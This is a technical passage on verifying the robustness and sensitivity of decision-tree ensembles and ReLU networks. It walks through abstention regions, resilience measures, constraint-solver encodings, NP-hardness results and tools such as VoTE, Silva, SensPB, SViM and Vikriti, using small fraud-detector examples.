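To get a tight bound, we have to add up the stumps on each feature before bounding them. Trees A and B above are both stumps on the amount. If we bound them separately and add a device stump that contributes at most 0.3, the total bound is 1.7. Merging A and B first lowers it to 0.7, which an actual payment reaches.

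The same argument gives an exact result for all pairs of inputs. If every combination of feature values is permitted, the largest score change within a window is

$$J(\varepsilon)=\sum_j\ \max_{|u-v|\le\varepsilon}|g_j(u)-g_j(v)|.$$

A designer can therefore compute the abstention threshold J(ε)/2 exactly for stumps, whereas adding up each tree's worst case usually overestimates it. Under L1 or L2, the attacker must split one budget among the features, so the sum of separate minima is only a bound. The argument also fails for deeper trees, because one leaf can depend on several features.

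### Cutting the box tree by tree

VoTE, the tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, pushes the starting box through the first tree, then each resulting piece through the second, and so on. It drops a piece as soon as its conditions contradict each other. Each surviving piece reaches exactly one leaf in every tree, so the score is constant across the piece. At each test, VoTE follows the smaller part of the box first, which tends to expose contradictions sooner. On MNIST, this made it about 5 to 12 times faster than always taking the left branch first.

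VoTE can start from an unbounded box, so it can check whether a claim about the output holds for every input. To check robustness, it uses boxes around test inputs, because inputs next to a class boundary always violate the claim that no small perturbation changes the predicted class.

Covering the whole domain is much harder than covering a small box. VoTE listed all the pieces for MNIST ensembles with up to four trees of depth 10, but with five trees it was still running after 72 hours. Trees trained on 784 pixels share few features, so few combinations of leaves contradict each other and can be ruled out. When VoTE only had to check small boxes around each MNIST test image, it finished the whole test set in 26 minutes for 300 boosted trees of depth 5. The attacker could change brightness by one level, within one 5-by-5 window at a time.

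Silva, the tool by Ranzato and Zanella, avoids cutting pieces that are already settled. It adds up the trees' bounds on a piece and then does one of three things:

- If only the original class is possible, it keeps the piece as it is.
- If the original class is impossible, it stops and reports the piece as a set of successful attacks.
- If the original class and another are both possible, it cuts the piece along the leaves of the next tree.

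Once Silva has used every tree, the bounds on each remaining piece are exact, so the method is complete. On MNIST, Silva took 147 seconds for 100 boosted trees of depth 10, compared with 974 seconds for VoTE. VoTE was faster with 25 random-forest trees of depth 10, taking 11 seconds to Silva's 20. The two tools' robustness figures differed by up to 3.6 percentage points. Ranzato and Zanella could not explain the largest differences, and the tools ran on separately trained models.

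| Method | Starting set | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to leaf boxes | One input | Exact for one tree |
| Clique search | Any box; tested around single inputs | Exact if it finishes, a sound bound if stopped early |
| VoTE | Any box, including the whole domain | Exact if it finishes |
| Silva | Any box that contains a reference input; tested around single inputs | Exact if it finishes |

### The unstable strips of a small tree

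Calzavara and colleagues start from the whole domain and look for every input at which an attack could succeed. They call the analysis data-independent because it uses only the classifier, not a test set. They illustrate it with a tree that first tests whether $x_1\le10$. When $x_1\le10$, the tree outputs +1 if $x_2\le5$ and −1 otherwise. When $x_1>10$, it outputs +1 if $x_2\le8$ and −1 otherwise. The attacker may change one of the two features by up to 1.

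The analysis labels each node with pairs of boxes and records how much of the attacker's budget each pair uses. In each pair, one box contains inputs before the attack, and the other contains the positions where the attack can move them so that they reach the node. The node for $x_1\le10$ gets two pairs, and the +1 leaf below it gets three.

| Node | Before the attack | After the attack | Features changed |
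|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1\le10$ | $x_1\le10$ | Same | 0 |
| $x_1\le10$ | $10<x_1\le11$ | $9<x_1\le10$ | 1 |
| Leaf $x_1\le10,\ x_2\le5$ | $x_1\le10,\ x_2\le5$ | Same | 0 |
| Leaf $x_1\le10,\ x_2\le5$ | $x_1\le10,\ 5<x_2\le6$ | $x_1\le10,\ 4<x_2\le5$ | 1 |
| Leaf $x_1\le10,\ x_2\le5$ | $10<x_1\le11,\ x_2\le5$ | $9<x_1\le10,\ x_2\le5$ | 1 |

No pair changes both features, because that would exceed the budget.

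An input is unstable if it normally reaches a leaf of one class and an attack can move it to a leaf of the other. Inputs with $x_1\le10$ and $5<x_2\le6$ normally receive −1, but the fourth row shows that an attacker can move them to a +1 leaf, so that strip is unstable. The fifth row adds no instability because its inputs receive +1 both before and after the attack.

Comparing all the leaves in this way gives six overlapping unstable boxes. If the classifier abstains (⊥) inside them and otherwise answers as before, it has the following outputs.

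| | $x_1\le9$ | $9<x_1\le10$ | $10<x_1\le11$ | $x_1>11$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2>9$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $8<x_2\le9$ | −1 | −1 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| $7<x_2\le8$ | −1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| $6<x_2\le7$ | −1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | +1 |
| $5<x_2\le6$ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | +1 |
| $4<x_2\le5$ | ⊥ | ⊥ | +1 | +1 |
| $x_2\le4$ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The original tree classifies (12, 7) as +1 and (8, 6) as −1. The new classifier still outputs +1 for (12, 7), because raising $x_2$ to 8 doesn't cross the threshold. It abstains on (8, 6), because lowering $x_2$ to 5 would change the class.

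An attacker who starts from any answered input can cause an abstention but never the opposite class. Leino and colleagues build this kind of global guarantee into networks, and here it applies to an existing tree without retraining. Two answered inputs that differ by at most 1 in each feature also have the same class, even if no single attack turns one into the other. An attacker could reach the same point from both by changing $x_1$ in one and $x_2$ in the other, and since both inputs are stable, each has the same class as that point.

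If the attacker could change both features, two more cells in the table would become abstentions: $9<x_1\le10$ with $8<x_2\le9$, and $10<x_1\le11$ with $4<x_2\le5$. In each case the attacker has to cross a corner diagonally.

The analysis also covers L0 and L-infinity attacks, which fit the earlier model of prices and budgets. Calzavara and colleagues leave Euclidean distance to future work. They prove that their analysis of a single tree misses no successful attack, and they conjecture that it raises no false alarms. In their experiments on single trees, it certified the same number of test inputs as an exact verifier.

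### Refinement for ensembles

An attack that changes an ensemble's vote must change the answer of at least one tree. The ensemble analysis therefore starts with the unstable pairs of boxes from all the trees. For each pair, it computes which classes the ensemble could output before and after the attack.

If both boxes certainly receive the same class, the analysis drops the pair. If the two boxes have no possible class in common, it permanently marks the pair as unstable. Otherwise, it picks a threshold inside the "before" box and cuts there and at the two positions from which the attacker can just reach the threshold. It then examines the smaller pairs in the same way.

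Suppose the small tree above votes together with two identical trees that output +1 for $x_2\le7$ and −1 otherwise. These two always form the majority, so the ensemble is unstable exactly where $6<x_2\le8$. The analysis starts with the small tree's six pairs and those of the other two trees. It drops four of the six immediately because the other two trees outvote any change. The remaining two pairs cover inputs near $x_1=10$ with $5<x_2\le8$. Cutting them at the threshold 7, and at 6 and 8, separates the part with $5<x_2\le6$, where the majority is +1 both before and after the attack. The analysis drops that part, and everything left lies inside the true unstable region.

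The user can stop the analysis at any time and treat every undecided pair as unstable. Stopping early makes the classifier abstain more often than necessary, but its answers remain certified. In each round, the program cuts only 5% of the pairs, starting with those that it has cut least often and that leave the fewest trees undecided.

### Resilience

The stable region also lets us test how much a robustness score depends on the choice of test inputs. In an example by Calzavara and colleagues, the small tree classifies nine of ten inputs correctly in each of two nearly identical test sets. It is robust at seven inputs in one set but only four in the other, where more inputs fall in the unstable strips.

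Their regional measure, resilience, adds to correctness and robustness at x the condition that a whole neighbourhood N(x) is stable:

$$N(x)\subseteq X_S,$$

where $X_S$ is the stable region. Since the analysis finds only part of the stable region of an ensemble, it gives a lower limit on resilience. In the illustration, both test sets have a resilience of 0.4.

The first version of the study used three public datasets: diabetes (768 records), cod-rna (59,535) and breast-cancer (683). The journal version added a fourth, sensorless, with 10,638 records from two of its classes. All features range from 0 to 1, and in the main experiments the attacker may change any one feature by a fixed amount, such as 0.07 for cod-rna.

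Calzavara and colleagues first created 100 nearby versions of each test set by moving every input to a random point in its neighbourhood. For an ordinary seven-tree forest on diabetes, with neighbourhoods reaching 0.04 in every direction, robustness ranged from 0.630 to 0.701, while accuracy ranged only from 0.688 to 0.727. The diabetes test set has about 154 records, so the range in robustness is equivalent to about 11 records. On the much larger cod-rna test set, robustness ranged from 0.650 to 0.686, and robustness on the original test set matched the highest of the 100 values.

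Next they compared robustness with certified resilience. They also measured the share of test inputs that remained robust at all 100 sampled neighbours. True resilience can't exceed that share, so it lies between the last two columns of the table. All the models below are single trees of depth 5.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Robustness | Robust at all sampled neighbours | Certified resilience |
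|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod-rna, ordinary | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.334 | 0.330 |
| Cod-rna, trained against attacks | 0.810 | 0.703 | 0.643 | 0.641 |
| Breast-cancer, ordinary | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Breast-cancer, trained against attacks | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Sensorless, ordinary | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.401 | 0.399 |

The ordinary cod-rna tree is robust at 43.3% of test inputs but certifiably resilient at 33.0%. Very little of this gap comes from imprecision in the analysis, because checking sampled neighbours already lowers the share to 33.4%. On sensorless, the drop is far larger, from 93.3% to 39.9%.

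On the breast-cancer dataset, training a tree against attacks raises robustness from 0.911 to 0.941 but lowers resilience from 0.874 to 0.793. This is probably because the training only has to move thresholds farther from the training points than an attacker can reach. A threshold just beyond that distance leaves the training point robust but makes some of its neighbours unstable.

The result depends on the neighbourhood, which the analyst chooses. If a feature can take only a few values, a neighbourhood may consist mostly of inputs that could never occur, which makes the measure too strict.

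### Scale

Analyzing a single tree took less than a second at every depth from 3 to 15. For forests of depth-3 trees on the diabetes dataset, the time rose from seconds with 9 trees to about 16 minutes with 17, using 20 parallel threads. The attacker's budget had a smaller effect: with 11 trees, raising it from one feature to five increased the time from about 12 seconds to 40. For the 17-tree forest, the certified shares stopped improving noticeably after about 120 rounds, so stopping early would have lost little.

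These are very small models. The implementation handles only binary classification by majority vote, so it does not cover boosted ensembles, which often contain hundreds of trees. Preliminary tests on MNIST also suggested that the analysis would not scale to its 784 features.

Much of this work is unnecessary for measuring resilience on a known test set. Verifiers that accept any box can prove resilience, although Calzavara and colleagues argue that ordinary robustness verifiers cannot readily do so because a neighbourhood contains infinitely many starting points. Suppose the attacker may change one feature by up to δ, and the neighbourhood extends ε in every direction. If every point in the neighbourhood is stable, moving between points in small steps, one feature at a time, shows that they all have the same class. Resilience at x then means that the classifier gives that class throughout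 d boxes, one for each feature. In each box, one feature may differ from x by up to ε + δ and the others by up to ε. Cod-rna has eight features, so each test input needs eight queries. If the attacker can change every feature, one ordinary local check at radius ε + δ is enough.

An abstaining classifier can also work without a complete map of the stable region, by running a local verifier on each input as it arrives and abstaining if the proof fails. This is fast for a single tree or an ensemble of stumps, but the time varies widely for larger ensembles. On 25 boosted trees of depth 7 trained on the sensorless dataset, Silva took 0.8 seconds per input on average but almost 23 minutes on the hardest one. The classifier can abstain when the verifier exceeds a time limit, and the guarantee still holds for every input it answers.

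## Searching all pairs of inputs with constraint solvers

A verifier can check a claim about all pairs of inputs by searching for a pair that violates it. It treats both inputs as unknowns and encodes two copies of the classifier as constraints, one for each input. It then adds constraints on how the inputs may differ and on which outputs would break the claim. A solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints, and any it finds describe a counterexample. If the solver proves that the constraints are infeasible, meaning that no values satisfy them all, the claim holds for every pair in the domain.

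As with networks, this is harder than a local check because the solver has to consider both answers to every threshold test, instead of only the answers the attacker can produce.

### The constraints for two small trees

Suppose a fraud detector adds the outputs of two trees and classifies a payment as fraud if the total is zero or more. Tree A first tests whether the amount is below 150 dollars, and tree B first tests whether it is below 100 dollars. Each tree then tests the device on only one of its two branches.

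| Leaf | Payments that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | Below 150 dollars | −0.6 |
| $a_2$ | 150 dollars or more, iPhone | +0.3 |
| $a_3$ | 150 dollars or more, Android | +0.9 |
| $b_1$ | Below 100 dollars, iPhone | −0.5 |
| $b_2$ | Below 100 dollars, Android | −0.2 |
| $b_3$ | 100 dollars or more | +0.1 |

The bank wants to know whether changing only the device can ever change the class. For the first payment, let $p_{100}$ be 1 if the amount is below 100 dollars and 0 otherwise, define $p_{150}$ in the same way, and let $q$ be 1 for an iPhone and 0 for Android. Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the payment reaches that leaf. The constraints are

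$$\begin{aligned}
&p_{100}\le p_{150}\\
&a_1+a_2+a_3=1,\qquad b_1+b_2+b_3=1\\
&a_1=p_{150},\quad a_2\le q,\quad a_3\le 1-q\\
&b_1+b_2=p_{100},\quad b_1\le q,\quad b_2\le 1-q\\
&s=-0.6a_1+0.3a_2+0.9a_3-0.5b_1-0.2b_2+0.1b_3
\end{aligned}$$

The first line puts the thresholds in order, because an amount below 100 dollars is also below 150. The second assigns the payment to one leaf per tree, the next two make that leaf match the test results, and the last adds up the score.

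The second payment gets its own copy of every variable and constraint, marked with a prime. Since only the device may differ, the program adds $p_{100}=p'_{100}$ and $p_{150}=p'_{150}$. A violation is a pair with $s\ge0$ and $s'\le-0.1$. The program uses $s'\le-0.1$ instead of $s'<0$ because solvers do not accept strict inequalities, and the two are equivalent here because every score is a multiple of 0.1.

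This program is small enough to solve by hand. The ordering constraint leaves three cases for the amount:

- Below 100 dollars, the score is −1.1 or −0.8, so $s\ge0$ fails.
- From 100 up to 150 dollars, the score is −0.5 on either device, so $s\ge0$ fails again.
- From 150 dollars upward, the score is 0.4 or 1.0, so $s'\le-0.1$ fails.

The program is infeasible, which proves that no change of device alters the class of any payment. Without the ordering constraint, the solver could set $p_{100}=1$ and $p_{150}=0$, which would mean that the amount is both below 100 dollars and at least 150 dollars. The scores would then be 0.7 on Android and −0.2 on an iPhone, so the solver would return a counterexample that no payment can match.

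Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph introduced this encoding in 2016 to find the smallest change to one given input that alters its class. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the encoding to search for sensitive pairs.

### Why nothing is lost

Replacing a continuous amount with two yes-or-no variables is exact for trees. Two thresholds cut the amounts into three intervals, and the ordering constraint allows exactly three combinations of $p_{100}$ and $p_{150}$, one for each interval. Every permitted combination of all the test variables is therefore a threshold cell, and the score is constant within a cell. The solver returns a pair of cells, and any two payments, one from each cell, that agree on the unchanged features form a counterexample.

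Each permitted combination must contain at least one possible input. For a feature that takes only whole numbers, Chen, Liao and colleagues use a single variable for tests such as $x<0.2$ and $x<0.3$, because no whole number lies between the thresholds. For a feature that cannot be negative, they set $x<0$ to false in advance.

Arithmetic on the scores can still introduce errors. Mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi use floating-point numbers and accept tiny violations of a constraint, so a proof of infeasibility depends on the solver's tolerances. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the leaf values by a factor α and rounding them to whole numbers. They round in the direction that makes a violation easier to find, so a proof that none exists remains valid. However, a reported pair may miss the required scores by up to (m + 1)/α for an ensemble of m trees. In their main experiments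 α is ten times the number of trees, so the shortfall is at most about 0.1. They required one score of at least 0.62 and another of at most −0.62, so a reported pair might reach only 0.52 and −0.52. A larger α reduces the shortfall and has little effect on running time, which stayed between about 16 and 22 seconds on an ensemble of 60 trees as α rose from 100 to a million.

### Other claims about the same trees

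To check a different property, the verifier changes only the constraints that link the two copies. The table applies four of the earlier definitions to the two small trees.

| Claim | How the payments may differ | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class is insensitive to the device | Device only | $s\ge0$, $s'<0$ | Proved |
| Score never falls as the amount rises | Second amount at least as high | $s>s'$ | Proved |
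| Device moves the score by at most 0.5 | Device only | $s-s'>0.5$ | Fails: 1.0 and 0.4 |
| Fraud at 70% confidence stays fraud if the amount changes | Amount only | $s\ge0.85$, $s'<0$ | Fails: 1.0 and −0.8 |

For the second row, the program requires $p'_{100}\le p_{100}$ and $p'_{150}\le p_{150}$, because a higher amount can turn a "below" answer from yes to no but never the reverse.

The small-neighbourhood property needs extra variables because the thresholds alone do not determine whether two amounts are within 20 dollars of each other. One extra variable could record whether the first amount is below 120 dollars. The program can then require that variable to be true whenever the second amount is below 100 dollars. Chen, Liao and colleagues add such variables on both sides of every threshold.

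Their program also covers logic ensembles, with a variable for each rule that is 1 when all the rule's conditions hold. Since several rules can apply at once, the constraint that exactly one leaf per tree is active no longer applies, so each rule's own conditions must directly determine its variable. Chen, Liao and colleagues run this check inside their training loop, on models built from up to ten trees of depth 5. They report training times but no separate verification times.

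### Why no fast method is known

The simplest global question about a tree ensemble is whether any input gets a score above zero. Researchers call this evasion, and Ahmad and colleagues credit Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph with proving that it is NP-hard. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

Ahmad and colleagues show that checking sensitivity is also NP-hard, even when only one feature may change. They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. They turn each clause into a tree of depth 3 that checks its conditions in turn. With m trees in total, a tree outputs 1/m if its clause holds and −1 if it fails. With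 four trees, the score, which is the sum of the outputs, is 1 when all the clauses hold and at most −1 + 3/4 = −0.25 when any clause fails.

One of these trees represents an extra clause containing only a new feature, the switch. When the switch is off, this tree outputs −1 and every input gets a negative score. When it is on, the score is positive exactly when all the other clauses hold. Flipping the switch can therefore change the class if and only if some assignment satisfies the original clauses, so any fast test for sensitivity to the switch would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

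The result also holds for any fixed number of changeable features, and when every feature may change. Running the classifier twice is enough to check a proposed pair, so the problem is NP-complete. It can be solved in polynomial time for a single tree, or when both the number of trees and their depth are fixed.

This proof requires trees of depth 3, because the version of the problem with two conditions per clause is easy. Varshney and colleagues show hardness even for stumps, using the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

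For the list 4, 7 and 9 with a target of 13, each number gets a yes-or-no feature and a stump that adds the number to the score when the feature is on and zero when it is off. A final stump tests one more feature, the switch, and adds −13.5 when it is off and −12.5 when it is on. Turning on the features for 4 and 9 gives a score of −0.5 with the switch off and 0.5 with it on, so the switch changes the class.

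Now suppose the target is 12, so that the last stump contributes −12.5 or −11.5. The possible sums are 0, 4, 7, 9, 11, 13, 16 and 20. A sum of 11 gives −1.5 or −0.5, both negative, while a sum of 13 gives 0.5 or 1.5, both positive. The other sums are farther from the cut-off, so the switch never changes the class. In general, the switch can change the class only if some subset sums exactly to the target.

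This is consistent with the exact formula for stumps in the previous section, which finds the largest score change without any search. The formula immediately shows that the switch moves the score by 1, so a limit on score changes is easy to prove for stumps. Proving that the class is insensitive is hard because it also requires determining whether the other features can bring the score close enough to zero for that change to flip the class.

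The hardness result for stumps also depends on leaf values with many digits. If the leaf values are whole numbers of modest size, a program can go through the features one at a time and keep a list of the totals reached so far, which stays short because many combinations give the same total. Rounding the leaf values, as Ahmad and colleagues do, would make this method practical for stumps. Their hardness proof for depth 3 uses only two leaf values, so the method cannot work for deeper trees unless P = NP.

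Stumps are also easy to search when only a few features stay fixed. Varshney and colleagues compute the lowest and highest totals that the changeable features can contribute, then try every combination of steps for the fixed features. With m stumps and at most k fixed features, the number of combinations grows no faster than $m^k$.

In the two-stump fraud detector from earlier sections, for example, the device stump contributes between −0.6 and 0.3, so changing the device can change the class exactly when the amount stump contributes at least −0.3 but less than 0.6. The original amount stump contributes 0.8 or −0.5, both outside that range. In the altered detector, the amount stump contributes −0.2 for small payments, which is within the range, so only the altered detector is sensitive to the device.

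### Making the search faster

Hardness results concern the worst case, and solvers often finish much sooner. Running times depend heavily on how the verifier writes the constraints.

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are weighted sums of yes-or-no variables. It gives every node of a tree a variable that is 1 when the input visits that node. The constraints require an input that visits a node and passes its test to visit the "yes" child too. They compared this with an SMT encoding, which combines logical conditions with general arithmetic. They argue that sensitivity resembles packing a knapsack, because arithmetic is needed only to add up the leaf values, and that general-purpose reasoning does not exploit this structure.

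They also compared SensPB with Veritas, which Devos, Meert and Davis (2021) built in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* to find the two permitted inputs whose scores differ most. Veritas chooses one leaf at a time, alternating between the two inputs, and discards any choice whose leaf boxes do not overlap. For the trees without a chosen leaf, it adds up the most extreme values compatible with the leaves already chosen. This gives an upper bound on the difference, and Veritas always continues from the choice with the highest bound.

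For the two small trees, suppose again that only the device may change. Before Veritas chooses any leaves, the highest possible score is 1.0 and the lowest is −1.1, so the bound on the difference is 2.1. After it chooses a leaf of tree A for each payment, the bound falls to 0.6. The scores of two 200-dollar payments, one from each device, differ by exactly this amount.

An upper bound on the difference between two scores can serve as a proof before the search is complete. Suppose a violation is a flip from a score of 0.5 or more to −0.5 or less. The scores must then differ by at least 1.0, so an upper bound of 0.6 proves that no violation exists. But a large difference does not prove that a violation exists, because both scores may be on the same side of the cut-off.

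Ahmad and colleagues tested one changeable feature at a time, with a limit of one hour per test. A violation had to move the confidence from at least 65% to at most 35%. The times are averages over the features.

| Ensemble | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT encoding | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| Binary MNIST | 50 | 6 | 14.9 s | Timed out | Timed out |
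| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | Timed out | Timed out |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Veritas, which searched for the largest difference, while SensPB only had to decide whether a violation exists. On the smallest ensembles the two took about the same time. SensPB's running time also depends on the required change in confidence. On a 60-tree ensemble, it took 16 seconds for a change from 60% to 40%, but more than 18 minutes for one from 90% to 10%. Pairs with such a large change are rarer, so the solver probably has to rule out more of the domain before it finds one or proves that none exists.

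Each of the eight features of the cod-rna ensemble could cause a flip of the required size. On binary MNIST, none of the ten tested pixels could, so each of those ten results is a global certificate against an attacker who controls that pixel.

Varshney and colleagues return to the mixed-integer encoding in a tool called SViM and add constraints that help the solver. A leaf is unaffected if no test on the path to it involves a changeable feature. In the two small trees, with the device as the changeable feature, these are $a_1$ and $b_3$. Both payments must reach an unaffected leaf or neither does, so $a_1=a'_1$ and $b_3=b'_3$. When the program subtracts the second score from the first, these leaves cancel. If a violation needs scores of at least δ and at most −δ, what remains is

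$$0.3(a_2-a'_2)+0.9(a_3-a'_3)-0.5(b_1-b'_1)-0.2(b_2-b'_2)\ \ge\ 2\delta.$$

The left-hand side can't exceed 0.9, because changing the device moves tree A by at most 0.6 and tree B by at most 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the constraint already fails, so the solver doesn't need to search. The new constraints follow from the old ones, so they don't exclude any counterexamples. SViM also has the solver maximize the difference between the two scores, which guides the search towards violations.

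The main experiments gave each single-feature question one processor core and one hour.

| Questions | Basic mixed-integer program | SensPB | SViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,290 with two classes | 153 timed out | 205 timed out | None timed out |
| 538 with more classes | 256 timed out | Not supported | None timed out |

On the two-class questions that took at least a second, SViM was about five times faster than SensPB on average and eight times faster than the basic program. With more classes, it was about 15 times faster than the basic program. Most of the speedup comes from shortening the sum, and stating separately that the unaffected leaves are equal adds little beyond that.

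The experiments covered 18 datasets and 36 ensembles. The ensembles with 800 trees had an average depth of 4 or 5, and those of depth 8 had 60 trees. The paper's abstract says "up to 800 trees of depth 8", which combines the maximum number of trees and the maximum depth from different ensembles.

Varshney and colleagues found that SViM ran faster when more features could change at once, up to the maximum of five they tested. They attribute this to a smaller search space, since fewer features have to match between the two inputs. Sensitive pairs probably also become more common, so the solver finds one sooner. If so, the speed-up may not extend to proofs that no sensitive pair exists.

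### Pairs that look like no real input

A solver can return any pair of inputs that satisfies its constraints, however unrealistic. On the Adult census dataset, SViM searched for two people who differ only in sex and get different classes. Without further guidance, it returned a pair of 86-year-olds who have never married, work 99 hours a week without pay, and have both a large capital gain and a large capital loss. This pair refutes the global claim, but an auditor learns little from it about how the model treats real applicants.

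Varshney and colleagues respond with two ways of steering the search towards the training data. One estimates how common each feature value is. For every interval between neighbouring thresholds, SViM calculates the share of training records in it. It then scores a pair of inputs by multiplying these shares over all the features of both inputs. The solver can maximize only sums, so SViM adds the logarithms of the shares instead. The solver returns the sensitive pair that is most plausible by this measure, though even that pair may be absurd.

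Multiplying the shares treats the features as independent. If 40% of the people in a dataset are husbands and a third are women, the estimated share of female husbands is 13%, although the data may contain none. To correct for such cases, SViM also uses an SMT solver to find up to 1,500 cavities, which are boxes that contain no training records, and excludes them from the search. Each cavity limits at most three features, and its sides lie at thresholds of the ensemble.

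The average distance from a sensitive pair to the nearest training record, leaving out the changeable feature, was 0.57 without guidance, 0.31 with cavities excluded, 0.26 with the product of shares and 0.17 with both. The combined method found a pair closer to the training data than the unguided search did in about 86% of cases, and a more distant one in about 12%.

The guided search on the Adult data found a 46-year-old with a doctorate who works 50 hours a week and has no capital gains. This is much more realistic, but the record also lists the person as a husband, and changing the sex to female leaves that entry unchanged. No search can avoid such contradictions if it changes one feature without changing the others that depend on it. An auditor would have to let the relationship entry change together with the sex.

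Maximizing plausibility only ranks the violations, so if the solver proves that none exists, the proof still covers the whole domain. Excluding cavities removes inputs from the search, so a proof that no violation exists covers only pairs outside the cavities, and an attacker can still send inputs from inside one. For a security claim, it makes sense to search the whole domain first and use the cavities only to choose a more informative counterexample.

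### Glitches

Even a realistic pair may not reveal a fault, because every useful classifier changes its answer somewhere. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look instead for places where the output changes and then changes back. A glitch consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ with increasing values of one feature and the same values of all the others. The score either falls from the first to the second and rises again at the third, or does the reverse. The glitch has magnitude at least α if

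$$\frac{\min\{|s(x)-s(x^-)|,\ |s(x)-s(x^+)|\}}{|x^+-x^-|}\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

The two stumps in the previous section that test the amount have a glitch. Their total is 0.1 below 100 dollars, −0.9 from 100 up to 150 dollars, and 0.4 from 150 dollars upward. They therefore classify payments of 99.99, 125 and 150 dollars as fraud, legitimate and fraud, respectively. The smaller of the two jumps is 1.0 and the outer amounts are about 50 dollars apart, so the glitch's magnitude is about 0.02 per dollar.

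A score that never falls as a feature rises has no glitches in that feature. A slope bound L limits the magnitude of any glitch to L/2. The middle input is within half the total distance of at least one outer input, so the smaller jump is at most L/2 times the total distance. This gives no limit for trees, because their scores have no finite slope bound.

In a model that Chandra and colleagues trained to detect breast cancer, a slight rise in one measure of cell deformity made the predicted likelihood of malignancy drop sharply and then rise again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

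The paper's other argument for studying glitches is that ordinary robustness violations are often harmless. A local verifier searched near 2,200 test inputs of a published model and found 258 violations. In 35 of them, nearby training records also had different labels, so a change of class was expected. In 137, the nearby labels all agreed, and the other 86 had too few nearby records to judge. A search for glitches around the model's test inputs found only 34. On another model, 2,341 of 2,352 violations were of the expected kind, and the search found no glitches.

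The tool Vikriti searches the whole domain by using three copies of the ensemble and requiring the two outer inputs to have the same class and the middle one a different class. The problem is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. The two thresholds behind a glitch can belong to a single tree that tests the same feature twice, although Chandra and colleagues state that they must belong to different trees.

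Vikriti found glitches in all 15 models tested. On one 22-feature model, it found glitches in 12 features and none in the other 10, taking about 29 seconds per feature with Gurobi. An SMT solver did not reach an answer for any of the 22 features within 5,000 seconds. Finding the largest glitch in a model was harder, and the search timed out on five of the 15 models.

These searches used α = 0.001, with features scaled to the range 0 to 1. This is a weak requirement, since two jumps of 0.001 at opposite ends of a feature's range would meet it. The number of affected models is therefore a poor measure of severity. The largest magnitudes are a better one, and on most models they were between 0.02 and 0.26.

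### Two copies of a network

The same method works for ReLU networks, but the variables represent hidden units instead of threshold tests. Suppose a unit receives an input z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, and outputs h = max(z, 0). With a yes-or-no variable r, the constraints

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,r,\qquad h\le z-l(1-r)$$

describe the unit exactly. If r is 1, they force h to equal z, and if r is 0, they force h to be zero. The number of on-off patterns is finite, and the score is linear within each pattern, so a solver can in principle give an exact answer, as it does for trees.

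In practice, the two copies of a network are harder to link than two copies of a tree ensemble. When only the device changes, both copies of a tree ensemble still give the same result on every test of the amount, and often reach the same leaf in most trees. In a densely connected network, changing one feature alters the input of every unit in the first layer, so the two copies may have no hidden values in common. Sparse weights help because a unit with no path from the changed feature has the same value in both copies.

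The small fraud network from the section on slope bounds shows how linking the copies helps a solver. Its fraud score is 1.5 max(2a − 1, 0), where a is the amount in hundreds of dollars, and its legitimate score is twice the account's age in years. Suppose the bank caps payments at 10,000 dollars and an attacker can lower the amount by up to 20 dollars. We want the smallest lead of the fraud score over the legitimate score that guarantees the payment is still classified as fraud after the attack.

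Lowering the amount by 20 dollars reduces 2a − 1 by 0.4, so the fraud score falls by at most 0.6 while the legitimate score does not change. A payment therefore stays in the fraud class if its fraud score leads by more than 0.6, and a 70-dollar payment from a new account shows that no smaller lead is enough. The network's slope bound of 5 gives a required lead of 1.0.

Solvers usually begin with a relaxation that lets r take fractional values. For a 70-dollar payment, the first unit's true output is 0.4, but the relaxation allows anything up to 1.39. After the attacker lowers the amount to 50 dollars, the output can be zero. The relaxed problem therefore requires a lead of 2.09, more than three times the true value. We can correct this by adding a constraint between the copies. ReLU never widens the gap between two inputs, so the unit's two outputs differ by at most 0.4. With that constraint,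 the relaxation gives the true value of 0.6.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use dependencies of this kind in their verifier, which computes the smallest sufficient lead for a given class and type of change. A mixed-integer solver gives an upper bound on that lead, and attacks on unknown inputs help raise the lower bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program. With a three-hour limit, the bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an earlier global verifier. A bank could use the upper bound as a certificate immediately, although the bank might then reject some safe payments.

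In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) also join two copies of a network, but they state the condition as a probability. They check that confidently classified inputs keep their class under small changes, or under changes to a protected feature such as sex. The probabilities come from the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A solver for piecewise linear constraints can't represent this function exactly, so they use an approximation with a known error. Their proofs are sound, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

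With two classes, this approximation would be unnecessary, because each probability corresponds to one lead. With more classes, the probability also depends on how many other classes score close to the top one. A lead of 2 gives 88% confidence when there is only one other class, 79% when two are tied for second, and 45% when nine are.

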